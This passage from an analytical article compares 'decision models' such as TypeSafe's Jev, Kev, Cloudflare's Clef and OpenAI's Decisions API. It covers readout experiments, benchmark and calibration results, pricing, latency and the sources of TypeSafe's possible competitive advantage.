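*Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, a study from November by Ritvik Rastogi, is broader. Rastogi trained five readouts on the same small model with the same 15 public datasets. One used the model's existing scores for the answer letters and added no parameters. The largest, adapted from a Cloudflare model, added 27.3 million. He also put one of the readouts on larger models:

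| Base model | Readout | Accuracy on the training datasets | Accuracy on five new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | All five | 81.3–82.0% | 76.1–79.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | One of the five | 85.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, shorter training | The same one | 86.6% | 90.8% |

The choice of readout changed accuracy by less than a point on examples that the models hadn't seen in training (the first accuracy column). On the new datasets, using a larger base model affected accuracy far more than changing the readout did.

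The simplest readout was also the most accurate on the new datasets. Its advantage came entirely from one reading test whose options were labelled A to D. When Rastogi replaced the letters with symbols, the readout's accuracy on that test fell from 76.1% to 59.3%. The base model's original training probably included many multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, and the simple readout could make use of that training.

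Dedicated decision models also share some faults with ordinary ones. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested what happens when an option's name conflicts with its definition, the problem described earlier for Jev. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, followed the name at least as strongly as two versions of Laya, an open decision model. Another decision model, Von, was unaffected because its software leaves the names out of the input. Changing how the software wrote the options into the input could add or remove the fault.

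All these experiments test the interface, so they provide little evidence about Jev's undisclosed training. TypeSafe may have trained its model so well that it would beat the others through any readout. Testing this would require holding the interface constant and varying the training. *Typed Decision Models* suggests comparing open models of similar cost that have had no extra training, ordinary training on the task, or training aimed at calibration.

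The closest evidence comes from Ibrahim and Zaki, who tested an outside attempt to reproduce RLCD, TypeSafe's training method, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The training raised macro-F1 by about eight points, but larger models without it still did better. This is weak evidence about TypeSafe's own method, since the people who made the copy had to guess how the original worked.

### How quickly the copies appeared

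Jared Palmer built one of the first copies, Kev, on the open model Qwen 3.5, in sizes of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Willison described it on 21 September, six days after Jev's launch. By then, somebody had also set up JevBench, a benchmark for such models. *Typed Decision Models* counted at least fifteen open systems in the papers from the first nine days, and by November one public leaderboard listed about 150.

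Training a small model of this kind costs very little. Rastogi's cheapest run took 6.9 hours on one H100 chip, which would come to about $17 at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. That covers only the final run for a very small model. It excludes earlier experiments and the cost of training Qwen3, which its developer, Alibaba, has already paid.

A developer can also skip the training. Zhang and colleagues at Nokia read decisions from unmodified open models and tested them on 213 public JevBench questions. Accuracy ranged from 54.9% for Qwen3-1.7B to 79.8% for Qwen3-32B, and correcting for option order did not measurably change it. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore get a better decision model by starting from a better open model.

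Large companies released similar products within weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a global network for websites, announced Clef on 1 October. Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) reports that Cloudflare built it on Qwen3.8-27B and released the parameters for anyone to use. Clef was the first family of models Cloudflare's AI hosting team had trained. OpenAI opened a test version of its Decisions API on 6 October, three weeks after Jev's launch. It ran the service on GPT-6 Luna, so it didn't need a separate family of models. Amazon's Strands Labs and the search company Perplexity also released decision models.

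These products show that a company with an existing language model and hosting service can enter the market quickly. They also limit what TypeSafe can charge. OpenAI's service costs $0.10 per million input tokens, about 2.4 times Jev's price, but Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter model costs $0.02, less than half. In *Clef-omni adds audio and video input*, Cloudflare announced a price cut for its smaller model, Clef-flash, from $0.090 to $0.038, just below Jev's $0.042. In return, Cloudflare reduced the longest input the hosted model accepts from 64,000 tokens to 24,000, which it said would affect only 0.24% of requests.

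### Where Jev wins and where it loses

Against Kev, Jev's main advantage in *TypedBench* was the quality of its probabilities. These are the results on two questions about support tickets:

| Question | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Answers that changed with the framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which queue? | Jev | 100% | 0.015 | 2.9% |
| | Kev-4B | 100% | 0.106 | 3.2% |
| | Kev-9B | 100% | 0.100 | 0.9% |
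| Is the customer angry? | Jev | 99.7% | 0.055 | 0.3% |
| | Kev-4B | 97.3% | 0.129 | 4.5% |

All three models chose the right queue every time, but the Kev models gave their correct answers probabilities that were about 10 points too low on average. A program that sends answers below 0.90 to a person could send many of those correct answers needlessly. Jev didn't lead on everything, since Kev-9B was steadier on the queue question.

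*Typed Decision Models* found that neither Jev nor the open models were consistently better. On Ibrahim and Zaki's social-science tasks, Jev beat the best open decision system. Cheng and colleagues' this-that-model-1.0 got 64 of 68 questions right and Jev got 52, but Cheng and colleagues chose the questions and had trained their model for the kind of grid-world decision on which it beat Jev. In the larger benchmark described earlier, SII-Decision-27B finished less than a point ahead of Jev.

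Cloudflare's comparison covers ten benchmarks, and one of its models scored highest on seven. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | Jev | Clef | Clef-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, banking queries | 79.7 | 94.2 | 90.9 |
| CLINC150, requests to an assistant | 89.3 | 97.4 | 66.8 |
| PhishNChips, phishing | 62.6 | 79.6 | 75.1 |
| BFCL, choosing software tools | 95.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Home appliances | 52.3 | 83.0 | 97.7 |

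Cloudflare sells the winning models, but its figures for Jev look fair. The macro-F1 scores it reports for Jev on BANKING77 and CLINC150 are within half a point of the accuracy that Deußer and colleagues measured independently, although macro-F1 and accuracy are different metrics.

Clef's lead on BANKING77 may partly reflect training on similar examples. A model does better on the dataset's overlapping categories if it has learned how the labellers usually separated them. The dataset comes with about 10,000 public training examples, and Rastogi included them in his training mix. Cloudflare hasn't published Clef's training data, so it isn't clear whether Clef was trained on them too. A bank sorting its own queries into its own categories can't assume that the 14-point lead will carry over.

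Jev had a much larger lead on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 78.3 to Clef's 48.0. A 30-point gap suggests a real difference in knowledge or reasoning, although some of the questions may have been in Jev's training data. The gap also suggests that TypeSafe has more than a thin layer of code over the kind of open model Cloudflare used. Most customers don't need graduate-level science, but the same ability could help with legal or technical documents.

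Two companies tested decision models on tasks closer to their customers' work. In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the email security company Abnormal ran 40 models, including 34 open decision models, on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on hard cases from its business. The score combined how well each model sorted the mail, named the type of attack and caught attacks with few false alarms. Jev and OpenAI's service both scored well above the open models available at their price.

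Abnormal then applied a stricter standard, because customers never see the emails its software flags as attacks. It measured how many attacks each model could catch when 99% of the emails it flagged were real attacks. Every open model Abnormal hosted caught only a small fraction. OpenAI's service caught most of the attacks found by luna-6-max, a slower and more expensive chat-model setup. By this standard, OpenAI had a better product than Jev soon after Jev's launch, and Jev remained a sensible choice only because of its price.

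Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* tested whether reordering the list of options changed a model's answers. Laya changed 4 of 60 answers on closely related payment queries. Decider-2B, an open Amazon model with 2 billion parameters, matched Jev by changing none, though with only 60 queries, either model could still change up to about 5% of its answers in general. Snowflake, a data storage company, was also testing its own decision model with selected customers.

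By 12 November, newer companies had reached the top of an independent ranking. *Drex Max Named the Leading Decision Model* (2026), a press release from the startup Nace.AI, announced that its model ranked first on the Decision Index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index rewards correct answers and good calibration and checks whether a model stays consistent when the question changes form. Two other models, SubQ Snap 1.2 and GLiDE v1.2, also scored 73 after rounding. Nace.AI had an interest in publicizing the result, but it didn't run the tests.

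### What could keep TypeSafe ahead

TypeSafe's strongest claim is about training. ynet's *בלי הזיות* describes RLCD as teaching a model to know when it is unsure. Researchers already had a general way to do this, called a proper scoring rule. One version gives a model the reward

−(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the probability it states and *y* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the statement has a real chance *q* of being true, the average reward is

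−[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²]

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. With a real chance of 70%, stating 0.70 costs 0.21 on average. Stating 0.50 costs 0.25, and claiming certainty costs 0.30. The model therefore earns the most by giving an honest probability.

Researchers had used rewards of this kind to train language models before Jev's release, and Cheng and colleagues put the same penalty into this-that-model-1.0. TypeSafe may have found a better reward or a better way to apply it, but the general idea was available to everyone. Rivals can also correct a model's probabilities after training. Zhang and colleagues cut the average calibration error on one task from 0.223 to 0.088 by fitting a single number, but they needed 100 to 500 labelled examples of each question. A model that is well calibrated from the start would save customers that work, and Jev is well calibrated on some tasks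 but not others.

The training data could be harder to copy than the method. TypeSafe had about two years before the launch to collect or create examples, and it may have found good ways to produce questions with reliable answers. Its customers' requests could add to that data, but Firerun's *Netlify's AI Gateway Gets a Model Built to Decide, Not Chat* (2026) reports that the hosting companies Vercel and Netlify let customers prohibit training on their requests. Requests also rarely come with the right answers, so a large number of them wouldn't necessarily improve the model.

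TypeSafe may have an advantage in running its model efficiently, especially on long texts. After Cloudflare improved its software, Clef took a median of 152 milliseconds on inputs of about 800 tokens, close to Jev's fastest results elsewhere. At about 16,000 tokens, Clef took 1.64 seconds, while Jev took 0.42 seconds in the Sydney test. The two measurements used different networks and questions, but the gap is probably too large for distance alone to explain.

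Rivals can also improve efficiency. Cloudflare made Clef 1.7 to 2 times faster without changing the model, partly by moving it to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In its launch tests, Cloudflare measured a median of 39 milliseconds for Clef-flash, 209 for Clef and 524 for Jev. Jev's 524 milliseconds is slower than its usual result in independent tests. Cloudflare can also run its models in many cities, which reduces travel time for requests. TypeSafe would need machines in more places to match that.

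Early adoption also gave TypeSafe a lead. Vercel offered Jev to its customers the day after the launch, and Netlify followed a day later. Many developers tried Jev before any serious rival existed, and its request format became something of a standard. Understanding AI wrote in October that, based on anecdotes, Jev still seemed the strongest decision model, but that it was unclear whether others would soon catch up.

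TypeSafe has also kept adding features. Le Fil IA described Jev as text-only in mid-October, after Cloudflare had advertised image input as an advantage of Clef. According to *VisualJevBench* (2026), Jev accepted images by November and could mark an object's position in them. Cloudflare has since added audio and video to its range. A new feature seems to give either company a lead of weeks or months.

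A shared request format makes it easy to leave Jev as well as to adopt it. Cloudflare copied the format so that a developer can switch to Clef by changing the address and the model's name. The thresholds are harder to transfer because the developer has to recheck them on labelled examples for the new model.
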